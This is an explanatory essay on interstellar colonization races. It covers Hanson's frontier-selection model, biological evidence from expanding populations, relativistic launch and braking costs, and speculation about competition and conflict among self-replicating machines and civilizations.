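The 2008 chapter adds that these colonists would risk going much slower for a small chance of going much faster, because a moderate speed would never bring them back to the edge.

Crowding also gives colonists a reason to cooperate, because when two allied seeds aim for the same oasis, one seed is wasted. Hanson suggests that the race might select for *threads*. A thread is a long volume of space that ends at a patch of the front and trails behind a group of cooperating colonists and their descendants. The colonists in a thread agree on targets and keep outsiders away, so they face crowding only along its surface. Threads that work well gradually take over more of the front.

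Wei Dai, a participant in the mailing-list discussion of the 1998 paper, asked whether the pressure for speed would then apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but thought someone would have to build a model to find out. He doesn't offer a model for threads either. Threads do show that colonies can cooperate even under harsh competition. Selection at the front would favor or weed out cooperation depending on whether it sped colonies up or slowed them down.

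### The burnt-over region

Most colonized space ends up far behind the front, so what it looks like depends on what happens to the stragglers. In the 1998 model, stragglers keep their ancestors' priorities and hurry after the front. Nearly all of a colony's seeds leave in one wave, and if the launch slows the colony's growth, whoever remains wants to leave as soon as possible. They ignore resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

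He expected such a burnt-over region to contain a few oases that nobody ever settled. An oasis has the resources for only a limited number of seeds, so once very few free targets remain, searching for them is no longer worthwhile. He also listed signs to look for, starting with a wall of activity at the front's current position. Nearby resources that support fast growth should be gone, with abandoned mines and launchers where they used to be. Wrecked seeds and traces of their exhaust might also remain.

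The argument's weak point is its claim that nobody stays. When Hanson announced the paper in 1998, one reader objected that mutations among the pioneers would produce squatters, and that squatters would follow the pioneers anyway. Hanson replied that this sounded plausible but that he had not modelled it. The paper allows for slower waves of settlers who live on what the first wave left. Hanson calculated that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved less than 79 percent as fast. In the example above, the slower lineage moves 80 percent as fast as the faster one, so it would follow through just over half the region.

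By 2008 Hanson had largely conceded the point. If colonists leave even a few settlers at a few oases, those settlers can develop their own systems and then repopulate the neighbourhood, turning it from "dead and empty to lively and full". The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind, because doing so takes few resources. Hanson also assumes that holding a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first settlers to stay would keep it. An empty interior therefore requires almost every lineage to leave nobody behind, which is far less plausible than a fast frontier.

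Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that the assumptions of the 2008 chapter would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now, and he thought even that would be good for a forecast so far ahead. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the planetary-science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper containing the mathematics. Nine years later, he still cited it as a working paper.

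### Toads, plants and beetles

Hanson's argument holds only if colonists vary enough, offspring resemble their parents enough, and enough generations pass. Living populations that spread into new territory meet these conditions, and biologists have measured what happens to them.

The best-known case is the cane toad, which people introduced to Australia in the 1930s. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that its spread across the tropical north accelerated from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year over 80 years. Toads at the front travel faster and farther than toads from long-settled areas, and their offspring inherit this tendency. Biologists attribute this partly to *spatial sorting*, in which the toads that move farthest in each generation end up together at the front, where they can only breed with one another.

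*The accelerating anuran* (2020) found that differences in how toads move persist in animals raised in captivity under the same conditions, so the environment alone does not explain them. Body shape changed less consistently. Relative leg length first fell as the toads crossed Australia and rose again only near the front, according to *It is lonely at the front* (2016). A wild invasion also happens only once, with no control group, and *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (2021) notes that most field studies infer faster dispersal from indirect evidence.

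Laboratory experiments supply the missing control, a population that spreads without evolving. *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes* (Williams, Kendall and Levine, 2016) reports an experiment in which 14 genotypes of the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* spread for six generations from one end of long rows of pots. In half the treatments, the plants' own seeds produced the next generation. In the others, the researchers replaced each new generation with plants drawn at random from the original mix, so that the population could grow but no genotype could get ahead. In continuous rows, the evolving populations spread 11 percent farther than the controls, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.060). When the gaps between pots were 12 times the average dispersal distance, the evolving populations spread three times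 as far as the controls.

Hanson's seeds fly past many oases in one hop, so for them space resembles the continuous rows, where evolution made little difference. The large effect seen with wide gaps is therefore weak evidence for a race between stars, even though stars are also far apart.

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) started each of 18 invasions with 50 bean beetles in a chain of up to 144 connected dishes. In nine invasions, the beetles bred wherever they had walked to. In the other nine, the researchers shuffled the beetles among the occupied dishes after every dispersal, keeping the number in each dish the same, so that good walkers could not accumulate at the front. After ten generations, the unshuffled invasions had gone 8.9 percent farther on average, but their speeds varied 41 times as much,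 and the two slowest invasions were unshuffled.

*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) describes a similar experiment with flour beetles, which ran for eight generations in 60 landscapes. The populations that could evolve spread 6 percent faster, and the variance in how far they spread almost doubled. Beetles at the edge dispersed more readily when uncrowded, but their populations grew 9.9 percent more slowly than shuffled ones. The likely cause of the slower growth is *gene surfing*, in which a gene becomes common at a front because its carriers happened to be there first, even if it is harmful.

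Both beetle experiments support the direction of change Hanson predicts, since dispersal rose at the edge within ten generations. However, the average gain in speed was small, and faster reproduction, which the theory also favours, did not evolve in either experiment. Frontier populations are also not always rapacious. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015) also saw dispersal rise in laboratory populations, but densities were highest at the margins, and they suggest that the good dispersers there had become more "prudent" feeders.

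In the experiments, evolution made the beetles' progress more variable, and so harder to predict, but made the plants' progress less variable. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the difference comes from how the two reproduce. The plants mostly fertilized themselves, so the fastest type could take over the front intact, whereas mating between beetles breaks up successful combinations of genes in every generation. Machines that copy a whole design would resemble the plants, which favours Hanson. Machines that merge and trade parts, as Moravec expected, would be more like the beetles.

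### Luck at the front

In bacterial colonies, chance alone can decide which strain dominates the frontier. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) mixed two strains of *E. coli* that grew equally fast and differed only in the colour of their fluorescence, then put a drop of about a million cells on a plate. As the colony expanded, the mixture separated into a few large single-coloured sectors. Only cells in a band about 70 micrometres wide at the rim could pass on their genes to the next layer of growth, so the effective population was tiny and chance determined which cells stayed in it. Even when one strain made up only 5 percent of the starting mix, it still held two sectors at the edge of the colony.

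Luck can also outweigh a growth advantage. Gralka and Hallatschek (2019), in *Environmental heterogeneity can tip the population genetics of range expansions*, grew *E. coli* on smooth plates and on plates roughened by pressing filter paper into the agar. Some cells accidentally lost a piece of DNA that slowed their growth, and their descendants grew up to 20 percent faster. These mutants made up about half of the colony after three days on smooth plates, but on rough plates they did no better than mutants with no growth advantage. The colony spread faster along small grooves, so whichever cells happened to be in a groove took the new territory.

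Surfing does not always make a population steadily less fit. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* (2020) followed ten *E. coli* lines for 39 days and found a mixture of helpful and harmful mutations, without a constant decline in fitness. But the results from the rough plates raise a doubt about Hanson's model, which assumes identical oases spread evenly through space. Real stars are clumped, and some systems have much better materials than others. A mediocre lineage that happened to enter a rich region could beat a better one stuck in a poor region.

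Luck matters more if it persists across generations. Suppose random delays shift each generation's timing by about ten years. If the delays are independent, their combined effect after n generations is around 10√n years, while a steady disadvantage grows in proportion to n. A lineage that loses ten years per generation falls clearly behind within a few dozen generations. One that loses only a tenth of a year per generation takes about ten thousand generations to do so, or 400,000 to 500,000 years in the example. The advantage of a rich corridor can persist because the corridor can favour the same lineage hop after hop.

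Geometry also protects slower lineages. In Hallatschek's round colonies, the rim eventually grew faster than the boundaries between sectors could wander, so the sectors stopped eliminating each other. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) similarly argues that mutant machines that prey on other probes cannot catch the westward-moving front before it reaches the edge of the galaxy if they arise east of the home world.

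The same reasoning applies to a faster design that appears at one point on the front. Suppose the slower lineage has already spread 1,000 light-years in all directions when one of its colonies discovers the faster strategy. The slower front advances 0.20 light-years a year and the new lineage can travel 0.25, so it can keep level with the front while moving sideways at 0.15. If r₀ is the radius of the front at the start and r its radius later, the faster lineage has spread through an angle, in radians, of

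0.75 × ln(r / r₀)

to each side. It reaches the opposite side only when the front has grown 66-fold, to about 66,000 light-years. With a speed advantage of 1 percent instead of 25, the front would have to grow about four-billion-fold, far beyond the size of the observable universe. Small differences in speed can therefore decide a race between neighbours, but they cannot decide who holds the whole frontier unless the faster lineage was there near the beginning.

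Nearly all these experiments use rows or flat plates. In *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024) grew mixed *E. coli* as a ball inside a gel, which is closer to the shape of a front in space.

### Machines that plan

Hanson's colonists, unlike toads, might know they are in a race, and he thinks this could make his model more accurate. If colonists merely inherited fixed habits, such as a usual length of stay, selection would get their average behaviour right but adapt it badly to crowding or unusual oases. A lineage that wanted to win the leading edge above all else would work out the best strategy for each situation. If there are one or two such lineages at the start and enough generations pass, Hanson expects behaviour near the edge to come close to the calculated optimum.

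Machines also differ from animals in how they inherit. Error-checking can keep their instructions almost unchanged over thousands of copies, so variety would have to come from differences among the founders or from deliberate redesign. Redesign creates plenty of variety, but it can alter a machine's goals along with its engines, and then the offspring of a fast lineage may not pursue speed. Hanson's argument depends on enough change for fast strategies to appear and enough constancy for them to last. Animals get both from slow mutation, while self-modifying machines would have to preserve their goals on purpose.

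Planners can also copy one another. In the example, a radio message about the faster strategy would reach the opposite side of the settled region by the time the front had grown by half, from 1,000 to 1,500 light-years, whereas the faster colonists themselves would arrive only after the 66-fold expansion. Hanson's assumption that everyone has the same technology already allows for this. But a message can pass on only the method, so colonies on the far side that prefer to spend thirty years at each stop can go on doing so. No faster rival will reach them for hundreds of thousands of years.

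## How fast the front could move and what speed would cost

The rival lineages in the earlier example both flew at half the speed of light. A third lineage could beat them by flying faster, but it would pay far more for every kilogram it launched. Bringing one kilogram to a speed v takes an energy of

(γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The factor γ stays close to 1 at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c. At 0.5c a kilogram carries about 1.4 × 10^16 joules, roughly what a three-megaton bomb releases. At 0.99c it carries 5.5 × 10^17 joules, some 39 times as much, for slightly less than twice the speed.

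| Speed | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Years to cross 1,000 light-years | Years behind a light signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 4.5 × 10^14 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10^16 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8c | 6.0 × 10^16 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^17 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1,001 | 1 |

Accelerating a probe to 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes three and a half times the energy and saves nine years on a journey of 1,000 light-years. Slow expansion takes far less energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives the energy of a probe travelling at 0.01c as 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could produce in a few hours. That probe would need 100,000 years to cover the same distance.

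### Braking, dust and stops

A seed also has to stop when it arrives. If it brakes with a rocket, the launcher must accelerate the braking fuel as well, and the ratio of launch mass to landed mass is

e^(artanh(v/c) / u)

where u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take u as about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter, and apply the formula to a self-copying machine of 30 grams. With fission brakes, a probe that can stop from 0.5c weighs 31 tonnes at launch, and one that could stop from 0.99c would outweigh Jupiter. Fusion brakes bring the launch mass to nearly 14 tonnes at 0.8c. With antimatter, 3.2 kilograms is enough even at 0.99c.

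A magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against charged gas near the destination, could slow the probe without most of this fuel. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) favors it for slowing from the highest speeds, but the drag weakens as the probe slows, so other engines have to do the rest of the braking.

Dust is a modest problem at low speeds. According to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017), a probe flying at 0.1c would lose about 5 kilograms of shielding per square metre over six light-years, which a large vehicle can tolerate. But at 0.99c, a grain of little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Sandberg calculates in *Space races* (2018) that interstellar gas would also heat the front of a probe at 0.86c with 46 kilowatts per square metre, over thirty times the strength of sunlight at the Earth.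 A narrow probe stays cooler at the same speed. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, but a metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre would not get that hot until 0.99995c.

The time each colony needs before it can launch its own ships slows the front further. If ships fly at 0.99c and each colony takes 40 years, the figure Sandberg uses, to build up its industry and launch, the front advances at only 0.2c with hops of 10 light-years and at 0.9c with hops of 400 light-years. The front would be slower still if colonies waited to fill up with people. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* describes a simulation from the 1970s in which only populous colonies sent out ships, and the front moved at 6 percent of the ships' speed.

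### From one solar system to every galaxy in reach

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, take the long hop to its extreme. In their plan, one solar system launches probes directly at every galaxy they can reach before cosmic expansion carries it out of range. Each probe that lands builds its own industry and sends copies to all the stars in its galaxy.

The energy comes from a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. Automated factories build it by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. Dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the mass comes off in the last four. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power, and fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, turn half of that power into motion.

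| Brakes | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the fusion design, whose launches the sun could power in that time. The antimatter design flies faster, reaches five times as many galaxies and still needs less energy, because its brakes are light. The mass of the landing machine matters as much as the choice of design. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like a detailed design that Freitas published in 1980, the sun would have to power the launches for between 900 and 11,400 years.

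Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their plan. To expect one arrival, a civilization must launch e^(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the density of dangerous grains. At 0.99c, their figures give about 31 probes for each of the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the exponent would rise from 3.4 to 34, and each of those galaxies would need more than 700 trillion probes. Increasing the area of the probe's front from the assumed one square centimetre to ten would have the same effect unless the probe had better shielding.

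The 2026 paper *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes a much heavier probe, with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, and allows for 100 to 1,000 launches per galaxy. Accelerating the probe to 0.9c without crushing its machinery requires a launcher hundreds of times as long as the distance from the Earth to the sun. Trillions of launches would still use only about 0.1 percent of the sun's output over a few thousand years. The paper considers 0.9c to 0.99c the best range, assuming that the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. A probe at 0.9c could then reach about 72 percent of the volume that light could, and one at 0.99c about 97 percent.

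The cube rule overstates how far slow probes can reach. It implies that a probe at 0.5c reaches 13 percent as much volume as one at 0.99c, but in Armstrong and Sandberg's table it reaches less than 3 percent as many galaxies. Cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, and a slow probe travels for longer.

### Few generations or many

The direct plan is a problem for Hanson's argument, because his condition for winning the leading edge favors the fastest strategies only after many rounds of landing and launching. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, as few as two rounds separate the founders from their most distant colonies. Colonies would have little chance to evolve toward rapid, wasteful expansion, and the founders could more easily keep them to a common purpose. One of the main points in dispute is therefore Hanson's later assumption that no seed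 can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage.

A counter-proposal keeps the high speeds but brings back the hops. A swarm that collected matter and copied itself on the way could spread out and reach every part of a galaxy at about the same time. A probe that stayed inert on the voyage would land in one place and then need tens of thousands of years to spread through a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, so a swarm that left 10,000 years later could still take most of the stars. The swarm could also improve its engines in flight, and competition among its members would restore the selection that the direct plan removes.

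Matter in space is nearly at rest, so the swarm must either accelerate whatever it collects to its own speed or slow down to pick it up. Both take a great deal of energy. However, a 40-year stop adds negligible time to a hop of a million light-years, and in an expanding universe stopping can even extend a probe's range. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c would get 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years and returned to its original speed. Detours add more time. Flying at 0.999c instead of 0.99c shortens a trip by 0.9 percent, so a zigzag between galaxies that lengthened the route by 1 percent would cancel the gain.

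Near-lightspeed travel therefore does not rule out selection. A lineage that crossed a billion light-years in hops of 400 light-years would go through 2.5 million generations and could still average 0.9c. Ignoring cosmic expansion, though, a direct probe at 0.99c would arrive about 100 million years earlier. Short hops would outcompete direct flights only if dust or breakdowns made a probe very unlikely to survive the long flight, so Hanson's argument is strongest where seeds are fragile.

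### How much to burn

Even a civilization with no rivals might want to hurry if it values a payoff less the longer it has to wait. In a 2018 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that a probe could eventually harvest 10^25 times the energy that its trip used, but a long enough delay could cancel out even that return. Discounted at 7 percent a year, a payoff 100 years away is worth less than a thousandth of the same payoff now, and one 1,000 years away is worth 3 × 10^-32 of it. At that rate, a trip of a few decades to a nearby star at 0.1c would yield more than the energy it used, even after discounting, while a much slower one might not.

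Sandberg asks how much a civilization should burn to arrive sooner, assuming that it can turn matter completely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and burns the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

Burning 13 percent of the matter set aside for launches gives the probes a speed of 0.5c, and burning 86 percent gives 0.99c. The total loss is limited because only launch matter is burned and the number of destinations is finite. A solar system's worth of matter could send more than 10^14 kilograms of fast probes to each of the 10^15 stars in a supercluster, a large group of galaxies.

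Extra speed also doesn't require a much larger territory. The energy per probe rises in proportion to γ − 1, but the matter within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million, far beyond what ordinary matter is likely to survive, would mean gathering matter from a region only 464 times as wide. Sandberg concludes that even a civilization in a hurry would burn a very small part of what it could settle.

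In the model of *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even if they arise much less often than slow ones. When two groups start from the same place and can see each other's launches, Sandberg finds that the richer one wins, because it can answer every probe with a slightly faster one. A probe that leaves later can still arrive first, since over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

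A poorer group can win if the richer one is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sets out for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for the launch. It has to spend at least 7 years gathering resources, and it loses if it spends more than 40. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby systems itself.

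Sandberg allows that burning much more would be rational in two cases. Dust might make it necessary to send very many probes, or rivals might already be flying at the highest speed their probes can survive, so that each side could improve its odds of winning only by sending more of them.

In an online exchange in 2026, one side argued that a tiny fraction of available resources buys almost the maximum speed, so burning more gains nothing. The other side replied that energy costs climb so steeply near lightspeed that racers would have to burn nearly everything. This reply works against itself, since steep costs and tiny gains are good reasons to stop spending. The argument then moved from faster ships to more ships, with a simple model. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up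 with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each does best by spending 0.25 if the other does the same. They use up half of everything they own and split the second galaxy evenly, just as they would have if both had spent almost nothing.

The model suits a race between equally fast probes. If their arrival times vary at random, a group's chance of landing first equals its share of the probes. But the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a star into launches. The sun emits about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so a colony that used all its star's light for 40 years would use less than three trillionths of the energy in the star's mass. By the time it could use much more, the frontier would have moved on. Defenders of the race answer that colonies might convert matter directly into energy, for instance with small black holes, and then find new targets within range before anyone else did. The energy needed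 for relativistic speeds therefore does not by itself settle how much matter racers would burn. They could burn hardly any if they were limited to starlight, but might burn a large share if they could convert matter quickly.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In an earlier post on Reflective Disequilibrium, from 2012, Shulman asks whether a civilization that cares about anything besides expansion must lose the race. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that set out at about the same time. The *Locusts* want only to expand as fast as possible, while the *Eudaimonians* want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives.

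Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost as fast as the Locusts, because they can put off their other aims until the race is over. Their probes would carry the same engines, factories and navigation data as the Locusts', plus instructions to create good lives later. Those instructions might enlarge the stored data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than the random effects of collisions and uneven distances between stars. In an endless universe even this small lag would eventually decide the race, but cosmic expansion ends it after some billions of light-years.

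Even if the Eudaimonians kept up, the race would still cause waste, because they would burn resources for speed wherever the territory gained was worth more than what they burned. Shulman expects them to stop well before the end, since a colony near the limit of reachable space has few places left to send seeds. Half of a sphere's volume is in the outer 21 percent of its radius, so if the heavy burning ended when the front had covered 79 percent of the distance, half of the settled space would escape it.

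Hanson replied in the comments that the plan could work for a group with a large share of the initial frontier, but would require "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Others worried that mutants within the Eudaimonian front might drop the extra goal and pull ahead, or that defending each colony would use up the resources saved. Shulman's case is persuasive on speed, where the handicap is tiny, but it depends much more on the probes keeping their instructions for billions of years and on settled systems taking few resources to defend.

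### Moravec's second wave

The wave of cyberspace conversion in Moravec's last step could cross settled space as a signal. Scheffer (1994), in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi's Paradox*, pointed out that machine minds could travel by radio as data, far more cheaply than by ship. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) describes the natural order as probes arriving first to build receivers and uploaded people following at the speed of light. Probes are not too expensive to send, even though signals are cheaper. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that the cost of the first self-replicating probe is spread over all its descendants.

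A signal would take much longer to catch a fast front than a slow one. If a new design leaves the centre T years after the expansion began, and the front moves at a fraction v of lightspeed, the signal reaches the front in year T/(1 − v). A design sent in year 1,000 would reach a front moving at 0.5c in year 2,000 and one moving at 0.99c in year 100,000. Each settled place also needs time to rebuild itself after the signal arrives, so the conversion lags behind the signal.

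Beyond the front, expansion can go no faster than the fastest hardware, but better minds could make that hardware faster. In the earlier example, cutting the faster lineage's stops from 20 years to one would raise the speed of its front from 0.25c to 0.48c, and ships at 0.99c would then raise it to 0.90c. The new seeds could be very light, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a replicator's blueprints and controlling software need weigh no more than a few grams. Launched from behind the front, these seeds would pass the old robots in flight. A second wave could therefore overtake the first at nearly lightspeed, as Moravec claimed, provided that it consists of faster machines and not of software alone, but it could not travel "as fast as any warning message", as he also claimed.

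A fast front can arrive soon after its first light. The delay is D/v − D/c, where D is the distance from the starting point, v is the front's speed and c is the speed of light. From 1,000 light-years away, a front at 0.99c arrives about 10 years after its first light, and one at 0.5c arrives 1,000 years after. Observers would see the faster front cross the whole distance in about a decade, which leaves astronomers little chance of detecting one before it arrives.

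Frequent stops would give a distant observer more warning. If ships travelled at 0.99c in hops of 10 light-years and stopped for 40 years at each colony, the front would reach an observer 1,000 light-years away about 4,000 years after its first light did. A single seed sent straight to the observer would still arrive about ten years after the first light.

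## How machines compete once their neighbours have taken the free space

Even a front at nearly the speed of light opens up territory more slowly than machines could fill it. If the front moves outward at speed v for t years, the settled region is a ball with a volume of

(4/3)π(vt)³

The volume of the expanding ball grows as the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate after t years is 3/t, or about 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. An industry that doubles at regular intervals grows at a constant rate for as long as it has material. If it doubles every year, its growth rate exceeds the ball's after 4.3 years, about the time light takes to reach the nearest star.

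If one star's industry doubled every year, in 37 years it would be large enough for every star in a galaxy of 10^11 stars. Crossing that galaxy takes about 100,000 years even at lightspeed. Machines that doubled only once per millennium would run out of room too, since 37 doublings would take them just 37,000 years. The galaxy is also a thin disc, so once the settled region is wider than the disc is thick, it grows only as the square of time.

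The frontier's share of the settled region shrinks as the region grows, as Moravec observed in 1992. If the front moves at a quarter of the speed of light, and newcomers can still find unclaimed matter for 40 years after it passes, the frontier is 10 light-years thick and holds about 3 percent of a ball 1,000 light-years in radius. A machine that stays where it landed is on the frontier for 40 years and then has neighbours for as long as it lasts.

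### Frontiersmen and office workers

Moravec told Blair that robots at the edge would be like frontiersmen and the "urbanized" ones in the interior like white-collar workers. Interior robots would compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. In his *Wired* profile, Platt describes the same contest as each entity trying to make its own way of thinking "more pervasive".

A surrounded machine can still grow by rebuilding its own matter to compute more, and the cube law doesn't limit this growth. A thousand years into the expansion, the settled territory needs another 260 years to double. A machine that learns to get twice as much computing from each kilogram gains as much without moving, and it can keep improving until it reaches the physical limits of computation.

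Moravec's *The Age of Robots* describes an ecology of Exes in which some machines would live close to the sun and others among the comets. Large ones would sometimes divide or plant colonies, and all of them could barter inventions, skills and entire personalities over a communications web. He compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, with creatures that might be as large as planets. Machines that fell behind would be "eaten", though a few might escape outward and others might negotiate good terms for their own absorption in advance.

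### Why there might be little war

Moravec thought open war would be rare, even with machines eating one another, because superintelligent foresight should let most rivals settle their conflicts by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. This reasoning is sound if both sides foresee the same outcome, because the loser can then give up what it would have lost anyway, and both avoid the damage of fighting. But a machine has good reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strength. Moravec also wrote that forethought works poorly on entities more complex than the thinker, and a stronger neighbour would often be more complex.

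His other reason, which he gave to Platt, was that "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". A simple model of combat shows how far this goes. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that when a force of strength A destroys one of strength B, it has

√(A² − B²)

left. A machine of strength 1.2 that attacks a neighbour of strength 1 wins with 0.66 left, and a bystander of strength 1 can then finish it off. A machine of strength 2 keeps 1.73 and has little to fear from the bystander. The danger from third parties restrains near-equals, but it wouldn't stop a machine that had pulled far ahead from consuming its neighbours one by one, unless they combined against it.

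Moravec also expected machines to benefit from behaving decently. People can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember billions, as a credit bureau does. Trustworthy machines would find partners more easily than cheats, and "in the land of immortals, reputation is a ponderous force". Long life does strengthen the incentive to be honest. If one betrayal brings in as much as 50 years of honest trade, a machine gains by cheating if it expects to trade for only 20 more years, but loses if it expects to trade for a thousand.

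The argument holds only if other machines notice the betrayal and know who committed it. Moravec's Exes merge, divide and redesign themselves, so a cheat might escape its record by changing form. He partly addresses this by giving each Ex a "constitution" of basic principles that rarely changes, even as its design does, and that others could learn to trust. The slanted gifts of information in his 1997 essay are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they work only if the victim doesn't notice the slant. Reputation also gives less protection to those with nothing to trade. Moravec expects Exes to be decent, but in the same passage he says that being eaten may be routine for humans who leave Earth too late.

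### Settled systems as fortresses

Hanson expected the region behind the front to be much more static because he assumed that holding even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it. An invading seed has only what it carried across the desert, while the defenders have mines, factories and everything else they have built. He applies the assumption even to very patient invaders, but he doesn't derive it.

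If Hanson is right, the first settlers' habits could last for a very long time, however odd they are. The mix of colonists in a region would depend on which lineages passed through at the leading edge and how often each left settlers behind. If two lineages were equally common there, but one left settlers at one stop in a hundred and the other at one in a thousand, the first would end up with about ten times as many systems, even if it used them less well. The earliest to stay have a further advantage because they can seed the deserted oases nearby. Hanson thinks accidents in how colonists encode their behaviour could determine these habits. He allows that local selection might eventually favour some habits over others, but doesn't work out how.

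Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers what an advantage for defenders would mean for the ownership of star systems. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way past them, but a civilization that had already made every major invention would face no such surprise. If star systems were easy to defend at that point, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Giving each system to whoever reached it first would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest. Owners might still trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first.

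Moravec's laggards get eaten and Hanson's do not. The disagreement is mostly about the cost of attack, which varies enormously with distance.

### Neighbours near and far

A laser beam arrives without warning, but it can miss if the target has moved. If the target is D light-years away, the attacker has to aim using information that will be 2D years old when the beam arrives. A missile can steer as it approaches, but it travels slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has time to respond.

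| Neighbours | Distance | Age of the laser's aim on arrival | Target's drift in that time after a push of 1 metre per second | Warning of a missile at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around one star | Earth to sun | 17 minutes | 1 km | 55 seconds |
| Around nearby stars | 10 light-years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| In nearby galaxies | 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

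The drift figures ignore gravity. With a beam spot 200 kilometres wide, an attacker needs only one shot to hit a neighbour around the same star. At 10 light-years, it would need about 40 million shots for each moving target to cover everywhere the target could have gone.

In 2026 Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of conflict between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and have nothing left to invent. According to the analysis, lasers powered by all the stars of one galaxy could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. Anything on a predictable path would be in danger, including planets and the collectors around stars. A cautious defender would therefore take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of habitats that change course at random, which Millidge writes would make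 attacking it "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

Missiles are at a disadvantage because the defender only has to make them miss. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, given a year before impact, moves a missile more than 30,000 kilometres off course. Supplying that push with light from the side takes about 700 million joules per kilogram of missile, compared with 1.2 × 10^17 joules per kilogram to launch it at 0.9c. The defender could waste all but a millionth of its beam and still use far less energy than the attacker. The missile can correct its course, so the defender also has to blind it or make it use up its fuel. An invasion fleet is even worse off because it must brake for thousands of years in full view. Wiblin concludes that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first.

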